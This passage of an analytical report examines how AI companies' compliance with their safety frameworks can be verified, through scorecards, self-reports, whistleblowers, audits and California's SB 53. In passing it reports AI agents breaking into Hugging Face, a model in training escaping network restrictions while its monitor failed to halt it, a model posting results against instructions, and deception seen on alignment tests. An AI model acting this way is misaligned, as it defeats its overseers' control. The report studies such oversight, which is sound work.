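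Karnofsky can cite the same announcement in support of his view. Anthropic said openly that it had met a threshold when doing so triggered no automatic pause, and he believes it would once have felt pressure to deny this. But a company about to sell shares also has strong legal reasons to tell investors about such things, and Anthropic may not have disclosed this one especially promptly. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed an early warning threshold.

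Anthropic then slowed down somewhat, though no rule required it to. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, to January, and would wait longer if its security wasn't good enough by then. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that Anthropic used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues. The company will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help improve later ones, though Amodei recommends waiting 60 to 90 days.

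Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* describes a similar exchange from earlier that autumn. Nathan Calvin of Encode gave the abandoned commitments as one of his reasons for doubting the company, and Amodei answered by listing costly choices it had made, including delaying its Mythos model.

Such choices are good evidence that Anthropic will sometimes slow down for safety when its leaders think it wise. The old commitment was supposed to make the company slow down even when they disagreed. Anthropic could shorten the 14-day wait, or resume training early, without changing its policy.

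## Scoring companies against one another

A scorecard makes companies quick to compare by turning many judgements about each one into a single number or letter. But the best-known scorecards of AI companies mostly measure things like how much a company publishes or how well it writes its framework, so a high score is often weak evidence that the company did what it promised.

### How a scorecard works

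Anyone who builds a scorecard has to choose the indicators, the evidence rule, the weights, and the raters who will judge the evidence. The indicators are the questions that raters answer about each company, such as whether outsiders test its models. The evidence rule sets out what counts as proof and what raters do when there isn't any. The weights determine how much each indicator adds to the total.

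*A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposed seven criteria and 21 indicators, with grades from A ("gold standard") to F ("substandard"). The rubric grades a framework as a document, so a company could earn an A and then ignore its framework.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on the promises they made to the US government. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the text of 12 safety frameworks. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) gives nine companies letter grades for their overall approach to safety.

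| Scorecard | Evidence the raters used | Where the evidence ends | What a high score means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | What companies published about themselves | 31 December 2024 | The company published evidence of acting on its commitments |
| Stelling and colleagues | The frameworks alone | Before Anthropic's rewrite of February 2026 | The company wrote detailed, firm commitments |
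| Future of Life Institute | Public documents, press reports, test results and a company survey | 3 June 2026 | Experts think relatively well of the company's safety practices |

Only the first of these mainly measures whether companies kept promises, and those promises were not safety frameworks. The Midas Project's count of Seoul signatories is closer to a pure compliance score, though it covers a single commitment. All three scorecards stop before the attack on Hugging Face and the release of Astra, so they don't cover how companies behaved in the second half of 2026.

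### The White House commitments

In September 2023, eight more companies joined the seven original signatories of the White House commitments, and Apple signed in July 2024. Wang and colleagues split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators based on the original wording. They gave a company one point for each indicator where they found enough evidence in its own publications, and zero otherwise.

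The companies scored 53.3% on average. OpenAI came top with 25 marks out of 30, or 83.3%, followed by Anthropic (80.0%), Google (76.7%) and Microsoft (73.3%). Apple came last with 13.3%, though it had signed only five months before the evidence cutoff, compared with 17 months for the first seven companies.

The paper's abstract gives the average as 52%, and the abstract of the abridged conference version by Wang and colleagues gives it as 54%. The individual marks add up to 256 out of a possible 480, which confirms 53.3%.

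The lowest average was for protecting model weights, and the paper again gives two figures, 17% in the abstract and 22.9% in the results. The difference seems to come from Palantir, a data-analysis company. Wang and colleagues gave Palantir all three marks by default because, to their knowledge, it wasn't a frontier model developer. The 16 companies earned 11 of 48 possible marks (22.9%) with those three included, and 8 (16.7%) without them. The lower figure is the better guide because it includes only protections that a company had described. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each had two of the three marks, while ten companies, including Meta, had none.

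Default marks also inflated the highest average, which was 92.2% for labelling AI-generated audio and images. Eight companies got full marks because they made no such content. The other eight averaged 83.9%. Anthropic got four of its 24 marks by default. Without those four indicators, it has 20 marks out of 26, or 77%.

A zero is just as easy to misread. Wang and colleagues point out that companies had promised to publish information under only one of the eight commitments, so a company could protect its model weights well, publish nothing about it and score zero. Under the verdicts described earlier, most commitments that scored zero would be rated unverifiable rather than breached.

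A mark also doesn't always show that a company acted. Anthropic got one for detecting insider threats because its Responsible Scaling Policy indicated it had such a programme. OpenAI got one for advancing safety research because it had developed its Preparedness Framework. Meta got one for protecting children because it works with child-safety groups, although Wang and colleagues note that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. For the vaguest commitments, they gave credit for good steps even if the company also did things that went against the commitment.

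Small gaps between companies mean little. Two of the authors scored every company separately and agreed on 363 of the 480 marks, or 75.6%, before the whole team settled the rest. If both had handed out marks at random, each at the overall rate of 53.3%, they would still have agreed about half the time:

0.533² + 0.467² ≈ 0.50.

The scorers' agreement was about halfway between chance and perfect agreement. They initially disagreed on about seven marks per company, and OpenAI finished first, one mark ahead of Anthropic. The study is good evidence that OpenAI had disclosed far more than Apple, but it can't reliably rank OpenAI above Anthropic.

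The ranking also depends on how the indicators are weighted. Each indicator counts equally, so public reporting, with seven indicators, counts more than twice as much as protecting model weights, with three. If each commitment counted equally instead, Microsoft would overtake Google and the overall average would fall to 49%.

The top six companies were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety group. They averaged 74.4%, compared with 40.7% for the rest. Membership itself could earn a company two marks for sharing information, but this explains at most about 7 points of the 34-point gap. The members probably do disclose more, perhaps because they are larger or had already adopted many of the practices.

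Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments require companies to publish regular reports on what they did to meet each one. They praise a page where Anthropic lists its commitments beside the actions it has taken, but stress that the page doesn't prove Anthropic met them.

### Twelve frameworks and 65 criteria

Stelling and colleagues did their study at SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management. They took their 65 criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Raters scored each framework from 0 to 100% on each criterion, then combined the scores, weighted by importance. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governing the process.

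In the latest version of the study, the median score is 18%. Anthropic scores highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%, and Cohere scores lowest at 8%. Anthropic's score is for its May 2025 policy, which still included the commitment to pause.

The paper also calculates a "peer ceiling", the score of an imaginary company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion. For example, if one company scored 75% and 10% on two equally weighted criteria, averaging 42.5%, and another scored 25% and 50%, averaging 37.5%, the peer ceiling would be the average of 75% and 50%, or 62.5%.

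Combining the best parts of the twelve real frameworks would nearly triple a typical company's score, but only to 51%. The paper calls its benchmark aspirational because aviation and nuclear power have had decades to develop the practices it measures.

The gap between the ceiling and the median is widest in governance, at 75% versus 20%. Companies can copy the risk committees and internal auditors that other industries use, but most haven't. The ceiling for risk analysis is only 28%, perhaps because nobody has good methods for measuring these dangers yet.

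The ceiling probably slightly overestimates what companies can achieve, because picking the best of twelve scores also picks the raters' most generous judgements. In addition, a company outside the five leading developers got the top score on 24 of the 65 criteria. Stelling and colleagues suggest that such companies may find it easier to publish ambitious promises because they face less pressure to carry them out.

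Differences of a few points deserve little weight here too, since the paper gives G42's governance score as 38% in the results and 42% in the discussion. G42's third-place finish also warrants caution because SaferAI helped write its framework, as the paper discloses.

### Why a grade for text is not a grade for conduct

Stelling and colleagues graded the frameworks at face value and note that a company may do more or less than it writes. For example, xAI did less when it released Grok 4 without a model card, although its framework said it would share evaluation results. They also report that xAI's draft framework had specific capability thresholds, that Grok 4 exceeded the ones for hacking in July 2025, and that the final framework in August no longer contained them. A grade based on the text reflects the removal of the thresholds but not the missing model card.

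A framework's wording still matters to anyone judging a company's conduct, because vague wording leaves nothing to compare the conduct with. Stelling and colleagues tracked revisions to two companies' frameworks and lowered the companies' scores where the wording had become looser.

| Company | Earlier wording | Later wording | What a checker loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | Would notify law enforcement "immediately" | "may notify" | A missing notice is no longer a breach |
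| Google DeepMind | AI research speeds up substantially, for example to twice its 2020–2024 rate | Speeds up substantially from "historical rates" | There is no longer a number to compare with the evidence |
| Google DeepMind | Named three internal councils | "appropriate governance function" | Nobody can ask whether the right body made the decision |

Since looser wording is easier to comply with, it's unfair to rank companies on compliance alone without showing how much each one promised.

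What a study grades can also change how companies rank. Meta scores 21% in this study and Google DeepMind 20%, because Meta's framework covers in more detail how threats could unfold and how the company will monitor released models. AI Lab Watch, an independent project that looked at companies' wider safety practices, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. The two results are compatible, since a company can write a fairly good framework and do little else for safety.

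### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, published the fourth edition of its index in July 2026. Its staff collected evidence on 37 indicators in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety (plans for controlling far more capable AI), governance, and information sharing. Seven outside experts then gave each company a letter grade in the areas they knew best.

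The experts could weigh the indicators within an area however they liked. The institute converted their letter grades to numbers on the US GPA scale, averaged them for each area, and then averaged the six areas. It keeps each expert's grades confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether a C means that the experts agreed or that some gave As and others gave Fs.

| Company | Winter 2025 | July 2026 | July 2026 score (maximum 4.3) |
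|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | D | D- | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | 0.87 |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | 0.33 |

Letter grades can exaggerate small changes. A C+ starts at 2.3 on this scale, so OpenAI missed that grade by 0.02 points. Its earlier C+ could have been any score from 2.3 to just under 2.7, so its score fell by between 0.02 and about 0.4 points.

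xAI's drop is more substantial. A D starts at 1.0, so xAI lost at least 0.35 points, and it went from fourth place to seventh. Some of this may reflect silence rather than worse conduct, because xAI didn't return the institute's survey for the first time since the first edition. Taking part in the survey is itself one of the indicators, so a company that doesn't reply can lose credit for that and also leave the experts with less evidence. But the experts had other complaints too, including that no procedure connected xAI's thresholds to its decisions about releasing models.

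The editions aren't exactly comparable because the institute added two indicators, on serious safety incidents and on military use, and one expert was new to the panel. The institute publishes the index twice a year, so it's worth checking for a newer edition before quoting these grades.

Compliance is only a small part of the index. The indicator that most clearly measures it covers the Seoul commitments and is one of ten in the area of information sharing. If the experts weighted those ten equally, it would count for one sixtieth of the overall grade. Another of the ten is whether the company endorsed a call to prohibit developing superintelligence until there is scientific consensus that it is safe. A company could fully comply with its own framework and still lose credit for declining to sign that call.

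The experts also criticised Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening or dropping their pledges to pause. That criticism is reasonable, but a compliance score would record these changes as revisions.

The index's grades for safety frameworks rest on much the same evidence as the study of twelve frameworks. SaferAI supplied that evidence and the grading categories, and the institute's experts did the grading. The index and the study both rank Anthropic's and OpenAI's frameworks in the top two, but their agreement amounts to a second opinion on largely shared evidence.

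### Objections to the index

Mistral, which came last, told Axios that the index penalises companies that publish their models' weights (*AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*). It said businesses that use its models decide how to deploy them and can add the controls they need. It also argued that letting a few companies decide "behind closed doors" what is safe for everyone is a risk in itself, and that open models allow independent scrutiny.

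The objection is partly valid for some indicators. One indicator is whether a company stops customers from removing safeguards through further training, which a company that publishes its model weights can hardly do. Customers may also add good safeguards that the experts never see.

Open weights don't explain the rest of Mistral's result, though. Mistral could publish a safety framework, as it promised at Seoul, and it could have answered the survey. Publishing the weights also makes testing before release more important, because the company can't withdraw the model if it later turns out to be dangerous.

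Axios cautions that the institute has long campaigned for strong action against catastrophic AI risk and that several of its expert graders share that concern. One of them, Sneha Revanur, founded Encode, whose general counsel has publicly accused OpenAI of misreading its own framework. The institute says it chose experts without conflicts of interest, and these views don't make the grades wrong. But readers who think the danger is small would probably grade the same evidence differently, especially for existential safety, where no company scored above a D+.

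### How to score silence

Suppose a checker lists 30 duties in a company's framework. Public evidence shows that the company kept 18 and broke four, and there is no evidence either way on the other eight. If silence counts as failure, the company's score is

18 / 30 = 60%.

If the checker leaves out the eight undisclosed duties, the score is

18 / (18 + 4) = 18 / 22 ≈ 82%.

The company's conduct is the same in both cases. Its true compliance rate could be anywhere from 60%, if the company broke all eight undisclosed duties, to about 87% (26 out of 30), if it kept them all. The 82% score is right only if the company kept undisclosed duties about as often as disclosed ones, which is doubtful because companies have more reason to publish good news than bad.

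The best argument for counting silence as failure is that it gives companies a reason to publish. They control most of the evidence, and Wang and colleagues argue that companies could usually disclose more without harming their security or business. Leaving silence out of the score gives them a reason to withhold evidence. If this company had hidden its four breaches, its score would have risen from 82% to 100%.

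But the stricter rule can be unfair. A company that never promised to publish its security arrangements loses marks for keeping them private, even if publishing them would help a thief. The rule also doesn't reward honesty about failures. The company with four breaches gets 60% whether it admits them or conceals them, so Anthropic would have gained no marks by reporting its shortfalls in 2024.

The 60% score also mixes up two different things. The company disclosed evidence on 22 of its 30 duties, or 73%, and it kept 82% of those:

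0.73 × 0.82 ≈ 0.60.

Another company could score 60% by disclosing everything but breaking 12 of its 30 duties. A third could get the same score by keeping 18 and disclosing nothing about the other 12. Readers would want to treat these companies very differently, but they can't tell them apart from the score alone.

A fairer rule is to count silence as failure only where the company had promised to publish. Suppose three of the eight undisclosed duties were promises to publish a report, and no report appeared. Those three count as breaches, so the company has kept 18 duties and broken seven, and five are unverifiable. It kept 72% of the duties that can be checked, and its overall rate is between 60% and 77%, depending on how many of the five it kept. A scorecard should publish all three counts rather than just a percentage, so that readers can calculate any of these rates.

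### How an average hides a grave breach

A score that counts every duty equally can mislead, even when there is a verdict on each one. Suppose one company meets 29 of its 30 duties and scores 97%, but the duty it breaks is to halt development of a model at the most dangerous level. A second company with 30 duties halts when it should but publishes six reports a few days late. If lateness counts as failure, the second company scores 80% and ranks far below the first.

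Real scorecards also let high marks in one area offset serious failings in another. In the study of White House commitments, a company with no protection for its model weights could score 90%. In the AI Safety Index, Anthropic's C+ combines a B+ for information sharing with a D+ for existential safety, but publishing good documents doesn't make up for lacking an adequate plan to control a dangerous system.

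Giving duties different weights can help. In the example, the second company would overtake the first if the duty to halt counted for more than six ordinary duties. But nobody has a principled way to choose between a weight of five, which would keep the first company ahead, and a weight of ten, which would put the second ahead.

A simpler method is to keep the most serious duties out of the average. A scorer could fail any company that released or kept developing a model when its framework required it to stop, however well it met its other duties, and report those separately. But outsiders often can't tell whether a company broke one of these serious duties. They can't verify whether OpenAI complied with its duty to halt work on Astra, for example, so the scorer would have to leave the most important entry blank.

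## Evidence from inside the companies and from outside reviewers

Outsiders cannot verify compliance with many of the duties examined so far because the necessary records are internal to the companies. Five kinds of source can provide evidence beyond the public documents, and the table ranks them by how much they can usually prove about compliance.

| Source | Proof of a breach | Proof that a duty was kept | Main blind spot |
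|---|---|---|---|
| Full compliance review | Strong | Strong for the records the reviewer examined | Records outside the sample |
| Outside evaluator with internal access | Moderate | Moderate | Usually asks whether a model is dangerous, not whether the company followed its rules |
| Company self-report | Strong if the company admits a failure | Weak | Failures it hasn't found or hasn't published |
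| Current or former employee | Strong if they name a duty and an event, otherwise weak | Weak | One person's view, often limited by confidentiality |
| Internal reporting channel | None until someone publishes the outcome | None | Almost everything stays inside |

A company's admission that it missed a test is good evidence, much better than its claim that it ran every test, because it has little reason to invent a failure. The ranking of sources is only a rough guide, since an employee with a dated document can prove more than an auditor who spent a week reading organisation charts.

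### Why an honest company can look worse

The number of incidents a company publishes depends on how many happened, what share it found and what share of those it disclosed. A company that has ten incidents, finds eight and publishes all eight looks worse than one that has 30, finds six and publishes two.

If Anthropic hadn't gone back through its test runs, for example, it might never have found the three break-ins it disclosed in July, and its public record would now be cleaner. The same is true of the shortfalls it listed in 2024.

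Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues warn in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that bad press after an incident report can push companies to obscure safety information and outside assessors to soften their conclusions. Anyone judging compliance can partly correct for this by asking how hard each company looked for incidents. A report of no incidents would be reassuring after a search as large as Anthropic's, but we can learn almost nothing from the silence of a company that has never described a search.

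Even a candid self-report can omit a fact needed to judge compliance. According to Voice of Sikkim's *David Robinson OpenAI Resignation*, OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said that GPT-6.1 Astra had performed poorly on alignment tests and shown higher levels of deception. Jain's statement is probably true, since it reflects badly on her own company's model, but it leaves out what the Safety Advisory Group recommended.

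### OpenAI's disclosure targets

OpenAI has set itself targets of six and twelve business days for disclosing incidents. Whether it meets them depends heavily on the date from which the days are counted, as with the July attack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI disclosed on 21 July.

| Clock starts | Business days until disclosure |
|---|---|
| 27 June, when responders traced a security alert to a hacking evaluation | 16 |
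| 11 July, when the break-ins began | 7 |
| 13 July, when they ended | 6 |
| 20 July, by which time OpenAI had connected its agents to the attack | 1 |

Counting the disclosure deadline from discovery is reasonable, since nobody can disclose what they don't know about. But a company with poor monitoring can then take weeks to notice an incident and still disclose it on time.

The September record is better. A model in training got past OpenAI's network restrictions on Sunday 20 September, and OpenAI had published a report by Friday 25 September, the fifth business day. That meets the shorter target even counting from the incident itself. The Israeli newspaper Globes reports that the monitoring system alerted staff but didn't shut the model off automatically, which it was supposed to do. That failure should have triggered OpenAI's duty to review its safeguards.

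One timely report doesn't establish that OpenAI generally meets its targets. OpenAI took at least ten weeks, or about 50 business days, to disclose that an internal model had posted test results online against instructions. The targets may not cover such a case, depending on how OpenAI defines an incident. Outsiders can't see a missed deadline until the company publishes, so they can't verify its overall record.

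### Channels for employees

Employees often know about a breach long before anyone else. Anthropic has a written policy on reporting noncompliance and protecting those who report it. The March 2026 version added more ways to report and a route for informal questions about possible violations. The informal route is sensible because someone who isn't sure how to read a clause may be reluctant to file a formal accusation.

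*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) describes why staff may still keep quiet. They may fear retaliation or doubt that speaking up will change anything. They may also lose money if a launch slips or the company's value falls, which matters at a company preparing to sell shares.

Outsiders can check that Anthropic's reporting channel exists, but not whether it works. Anthropic doesn't have to announce confirmed failures, so even a successful report can stay private. The public could learn a good deal from yearly counts of questions, reports and confirmed violations, which wouldn't identify anyone.

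### What departing staff can and can't prove

Former employees can speak more freely than current ones, though not always. In May 2024 it emerged that OpenAI had required departing employees to sign agreements never to criticise the company if they wanted to keep equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo exposed the practice by refusing to sign. So the silence of people who left before then is poor evidence that they had nothing to report.

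Public resignations are often too vague to help judge compliance. Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's Safeguards Research team, wrote on leaving that "the world is in peril" and that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions. Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* notes that he didn't specify why he was leaving. His letter is a reason to worry about the company's culture, but a reviewer can't tie it to any specific commitment in the company's safety framework.

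David Robinson's resignation from OpenAI deserves more attention because few people can know better what the company's current Preparedness Framework was meant to require. He led transparency work on the safety team, according to *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026). In an essay in The Atlantic on 3 October 2026, he wrote that he had led the drafting of the framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 frontier launches.

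Robinson mainly criticizes OpenAI's culture of releasing systems, finding problems and then strengthening its safeguards, which the company calls iterative deployment. He argues that this makes periodic failures inevitable, and that the failures grow as models become more capable. He wants AI companies to run like nuclear plants or busy airports, with enough layers of protection that one human error can't cause a disaster. He says that in three and a half years at OpenAI he never knowingly met a colleague with experience of keeping aircraft or reactors safe.

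He also thinks better engineering won't be enough. Mowshowitz quotes him as saying on The Ezra Klein Show that alignment is a science problem and that "we don't know how" to solve it.

In the passages that Mowshowitz and the press quote, Robinson doesn't accuse OpenAI of breaching any particular clause. His examples are the Hugging Face attack and the September escape, both of which OpenAI had already disclosed, and Anthropic's admission that it had disabled some of its own safeguards by mistake. His essay is strong evidence of what a senior insider thought about the company's habits, but it gives little support to any of the verdicts above.

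He could probably help with at least one of them. In February OpenAI said it had always meant its rule on misalignment safeguards to cover only models with long-range autonomy. His answer wouldn't change the rule's wording, but he led the drafting, so he should know whether that was the original intention or a convenient reading OpenAI found later.

Robinson acknowledged hiring a public relations firm but said that speaking out was his own decision. The firm's involvement probably made his essay more polished, but it gives little reason to doubt the facts in it.

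His colleagues' replies were unusually favourable. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI called the core of the critique "substantial and correct" and described Robinson as sober and not ideological. He said practices that had worked for the models of 2025 were no longer enough. Another OpenAI employee, who posts as "roon", defended iterative deployment as a massive success, and said that if scaling much further is now too dangerous, the company will have learned this through iterative deployment. Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI, said Robinson was right and regretted having helped to spread the term. Brundage objected that shipping products with flaws the company already knows about speeds up releases without teaching anyone anything.

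OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the company was working to keep its models from becoming more capable than it can safely manage. He said it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to, and that it was improving security and real-time monitoring. OpenAI's pauses that summer and autumn support part of this reply, but they came after failures, which is the pattern Robinson criticises.

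### The dismissed researchers

Days before Robinson's essay appeared, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three researchers from its safety team. According to Voice of Sikkim, the company said it had parted ways with three people for violating its policies on accessing and handling sensitive company information. The Israeli news site Ynet reported that OpenAI accused them of sharing sensitive information with outside security parties.

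Whether the dismissals were justified depends on what information was shared and who received it. Passing trade secrets to a rival would justify dismissal at almost any company, but telling an outside safety tester about a hidden danger might be closer to whistleblowing. Neither account settles this, so the dismissals don't show that OpenAI punished anyone for raising safety concerns. Whatever the reason for them, they could make the remaining staff more cautious about talking to outsiders.

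OpenAI has also reportedly dissolved its Preparedness team. Doing so wouldn't by itself breach its framework, which leaves the safety decisions to others. Anyone checking compliance would need to know who now runs the evaluations and whether they have enough time and authority to run them properly.

### How a compliance review would run

A compliance review could settle many of these questions, because the reviewer would see the internal records. Homewood and colleagues describe the choices involved, starting with how to make a commitment testable. They suggest writing down the outcome the commitment should achieve, then listing "controls", specific practices that a reviewer can mark as present or absent.

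OpenAI's duty to act on signs that its safeguards are failing is a good candidate. A reviewer might test four controls:

- Staff record every alert suggesting that a safeguard has failed.
- A named person investigates each one.
- Someone assesses in writing whether the safeguards are still sufficient.
- The affected tests stay off until that assessment is finished.

The fourth control goes beyond the framework's text, which sets no deadline for the review. Any list of controls can make a rule stricter or looser without readers noticing, so the reviewer should publish the list and mark which items are interpretation.

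The next choice is what the reviewer may see. Organisation charts and board minutes show who was supposed to be responsible. Tickets and approval emails would show what OpenAI's responders did about the 27 June alert and who agreed to restart the hacking evaluations on 7 July. Interviews could show whether the people who approved the restart knew about the agents' message board, and the reviewer could check their recollections against system logs.

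Reviewers can't read everything, so they usually check a random sample. A sample can show what a company routinely does, but it is likely to miss rare events. If a company made 200 safety decisions in a year and the reviewer picks 25, any particular decision has a 12.5% chance of being included. Reviewers should therefore examine every decision about a halt or a crossed threshold and sample only the routine ones.

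Giving reviewers deep access creates a security risk. Homewood and colleagues describe a case in which an insider from Amazon Web Services noticed a weakness during a security compliance review and later used it to get into Capital One's stored banking data. AI companies have similar reasons to worry about their model weights. They can reduce the risk by having reviewers work on site and logging every file they open.

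No single type of firm is well suited to the work. The Big Four accounting firms know how to run compliance reviews and protect secrets but have little expertise in frontier AI. Organisations like METR have that expertise but know less about running compliance reviews and protecting secrets. Homewood and colleagues therefore suggest combining the two.

They also offer a "minimalist" version for companies that want to keep costs and security risks low. An accounting firm would review only high-level documents, and the company would announce that the review had taken place but wouldn't have to delay anything if the result was bad. They consider this a realistic first step. An outsider would learn very little from it, because the company could fail the review and disclose only that it had happened.

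The most demanding version of the proposed outside review is much more useful. The reviewer would have access to all kinds of evidence every year, the public would get a summary report, and the company would delay certain actions until it complied in key areas. The reviewer should write the summary, since a company could leave out the worst findings.

### How sure a reviewer can be

Brundage, who works at the auditing institute AVERI, and co-authors propose four "AI Assurance Levels" to describe how much confidence an audit deserves. Their cost estimates are very rough.

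| Level | Time and access | Estimated cost | What it can still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks to a few months; access to the model and a few internal documents | $300,000–$600,000 | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
| 2 | Months; decision records, internal documents and interviews across several teams | $1 million or more | Problems outside the sample; hidden training runs |
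| 3 | Several years; access to everything, with continuous monitoring | Several million dollars a year | Deception sophisticated enough to defeat the monitoring |
| 4 | Continuous; checks on the hardware itself and unannounced inspections | Several million dollars a year | Entirely new ways of cheating |

An audit needs to reach about the second level to support a credible verdict on compliance. An auditor at that level could confirm that a company followed its release procedure for a particular model, while an auditor at the first level mostly has to take the company's word for it. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues expected the second level to be feasible by the middle of the year but didn't think the top two levels were feasible yet.

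They also warn that an accurate audit of one model can give a false picture of the company. In one form of this, which they call "portfolio blindness", the auditor examines the best-known product and misses a riskier system elsewhere. A favourable audit of the models OpenAI was selling in June would have missed the unreleased research model that did most of the hacking in July.

### What outside reviewers have done so far

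Existing outside reviews have mostly examined Anthropic's arguments about risk. METR reviewed the methods, test results and descriptions of safeguards in the company's pilot report on whether Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 might sabotage its work. In another case, METR read an unredacted safety document and could tell the public whether the redactions were reasonable, which readers of the redacted version can't judge for themselves. Brundage and colleagues cite that work as an example of their first level.

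METR doesn't simply endorse what it reads. For example, it had doubts about Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. But like the sabotage review, that was mainly a second opinion on how dangerous the models are. Whether a company followed its framework is a separate question, because it could miss half its deadlines and still be right that its models are safe.

By May 2025, Anthropic and the Emirati company G42 had both committed to commissioning compliance reviews. As of 26 May 2026, Anthropic's log of policy updates contained no results from such a review. Anthropic never promised to publish results there, so the log doesn't show whether it commissioned one.

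Version 3.2 of Anthropic's policy, which took effect on 29 April 2026, gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust more influence over outside reviews. The Trust can now request an outside review of a Risk Report and is entitled to regular briefings, and Anthropic needs its approval when choosing reviewers. This approval power may be the most important change, because it stops executives from picking a friendly reviewer on their own. But Anthropic still proposes the names, and the new powers cover Risk Reports rather than compliance with the policy as a whole.

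### Evaluators inside the building

In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to embedding third-party evaluators in the company, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. An embedded evaluator could notice problems that a yearly review would find too late. An evaluator with access to OpenAI's internal discussions in May, for example, might have heard about the agents' message board weeks before the attack.

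Reuters reported that Anthropic had granted METR employee-level access, which is concrete progress on the pledge. In October, Pusateri said only that OpenAI was expanding its work with third-party evaluators. That could mean embedded staff or just more testing before launches, so it doesn't show that OpenAI has kept its pledge.

To be effective, an embedded evaluator needs both access and an agreement that lets them follow a problem into any team and publish findings the company dislikes. If the company can end the arrangement at any time, the evaluator has a reason to save criticism for serious cases. Evaluators may also become friends with staff after sharing an office for a year, which makes it harder to write a harsh report.

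### Who pays and who chooses

Companies usually pay for their own audits. Brundage and colleagues point out that financial auditing under this arrangement deteriorated into "rubber stamping" before the 2008 crisis. They say an auditor's fee should never depend on the result, but they don't think this is enough, because the auditor will still want to be hired again.

Other industries limit how much of an auditor's income may come from one client, typically to 10% or 15%. That would be difficult here because there are so few frontier developers. An auditor with equal fees from each client would need at least seven clients to stay below 15% and at least 11 to stay below 10%, so it would probably have to take on other kinds of work as well.

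Reviewers who work for free can also depend on the companies. METR took no fee for its Hugging Face investigation, but it needs the companies' cooperation to study their next models. An organisation that advises a company on its evaluations and then reviews its compliance may also end up judging its own advice. Homewood and colleagues recommend choosing a reviewer that doesn't sell the company other services, including model evaluations, although this rules out some of the best-qualified people.

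Brundage and colleagues discuss having insurers pay for audits, or a regulator using money collected from the industry. Insurers are attractive because they lose money if an audit is too generous. There is little evidence yet on how well these alternatives work, and the paper doesn't recommend one. Several of its authors work for organisations that could win auditing contracts, including METR and Apollo Research, so they have an interest in the market they propose. Their case for independent auditors is still sound, but it also applies to their own organisations.

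### Auditing a rule that is easy to pass

Even a fully independent review reveals little if the rule is weak. If OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group never met, a reviewer would still have to report that OpenAI had complied with the "may be reviewed" clause in its governance framework. Gallagher made the same objection to Anthropic's compliance framework.

A company can pass a compliance review, fail a review of whether its framework is good enough (which Homewood and colleagues call an adequacy review), and advertise only the pass. Auditors could reduce this risk by judging companies against regulations and industry best practice as well as the companies' own policies, as Brundage and colleagues propose.

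Homewood and colleagues suggest a more modest remedy that would fit within an ordinary compliance review. Reviewers would be required to identify the commitments that were too vague to test. They could then report, for example, that a company kept 20 commitments, broke two and wrote another 15 too vaguely to test.

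## Legal duties to follow one's own framework, and their enforcement

Since 1 January 2026, California's Attorney General has been able to seek penalties under Senate Bill 53 from a large AI developer that doesn't follow its own framework (unofficial copy of the law in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The law leaves most of a framework's content to the company but is much stricter about whether the company publishes the framework, follows it and tells the truth about it.

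### What SB 53 requires, and of whom

The law applies to "frontier developers", meaning anyone who has used, or begun to use, more than 10^26 computing operations to train a model. Later training counts towards the total. If a company spends 6 × 10^25 operations on a base model and another 5 × 10^25 training it to reason, the total is 1.1 × 10^26 and the law applies.

A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates had revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Most of the duties that matter for compliance apply only to large developers.

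| Provision | Smaller frontier developer | Large frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a framework and comply with it | No | Yes |
| Publish a transparency report with each new model | Basic facts only | Also summaries of risk assessments and their results |
| Make no materially misleading statement about catastrophic risk or how it manages that risk | Yes | Yes |
| Make no materially misleading statement about compliance with its framework | No | Yes |
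| Report critical safety incidents to the state | Yes | Yes |
| Send the state summaries of risk assessments for internal use | No | Yes |
| Civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation | No | Yes |

The last row is odd. Smaller developers have duties under the law, but its penalty clause names only large ones.

A large developer's framework must describe its approach to ten subjects, including thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment, the security of unreleased weights and the risks of internal use. The law puts few limits on what the framework says about each subject. A very lax rule on internal use would probably comply, although leaving the subject out would break the law.

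The company can also loosen its rules without anyone's permission, but it must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days of a material change. It can therefore lawfully avoid a commitment that isn't yet due by revising it.

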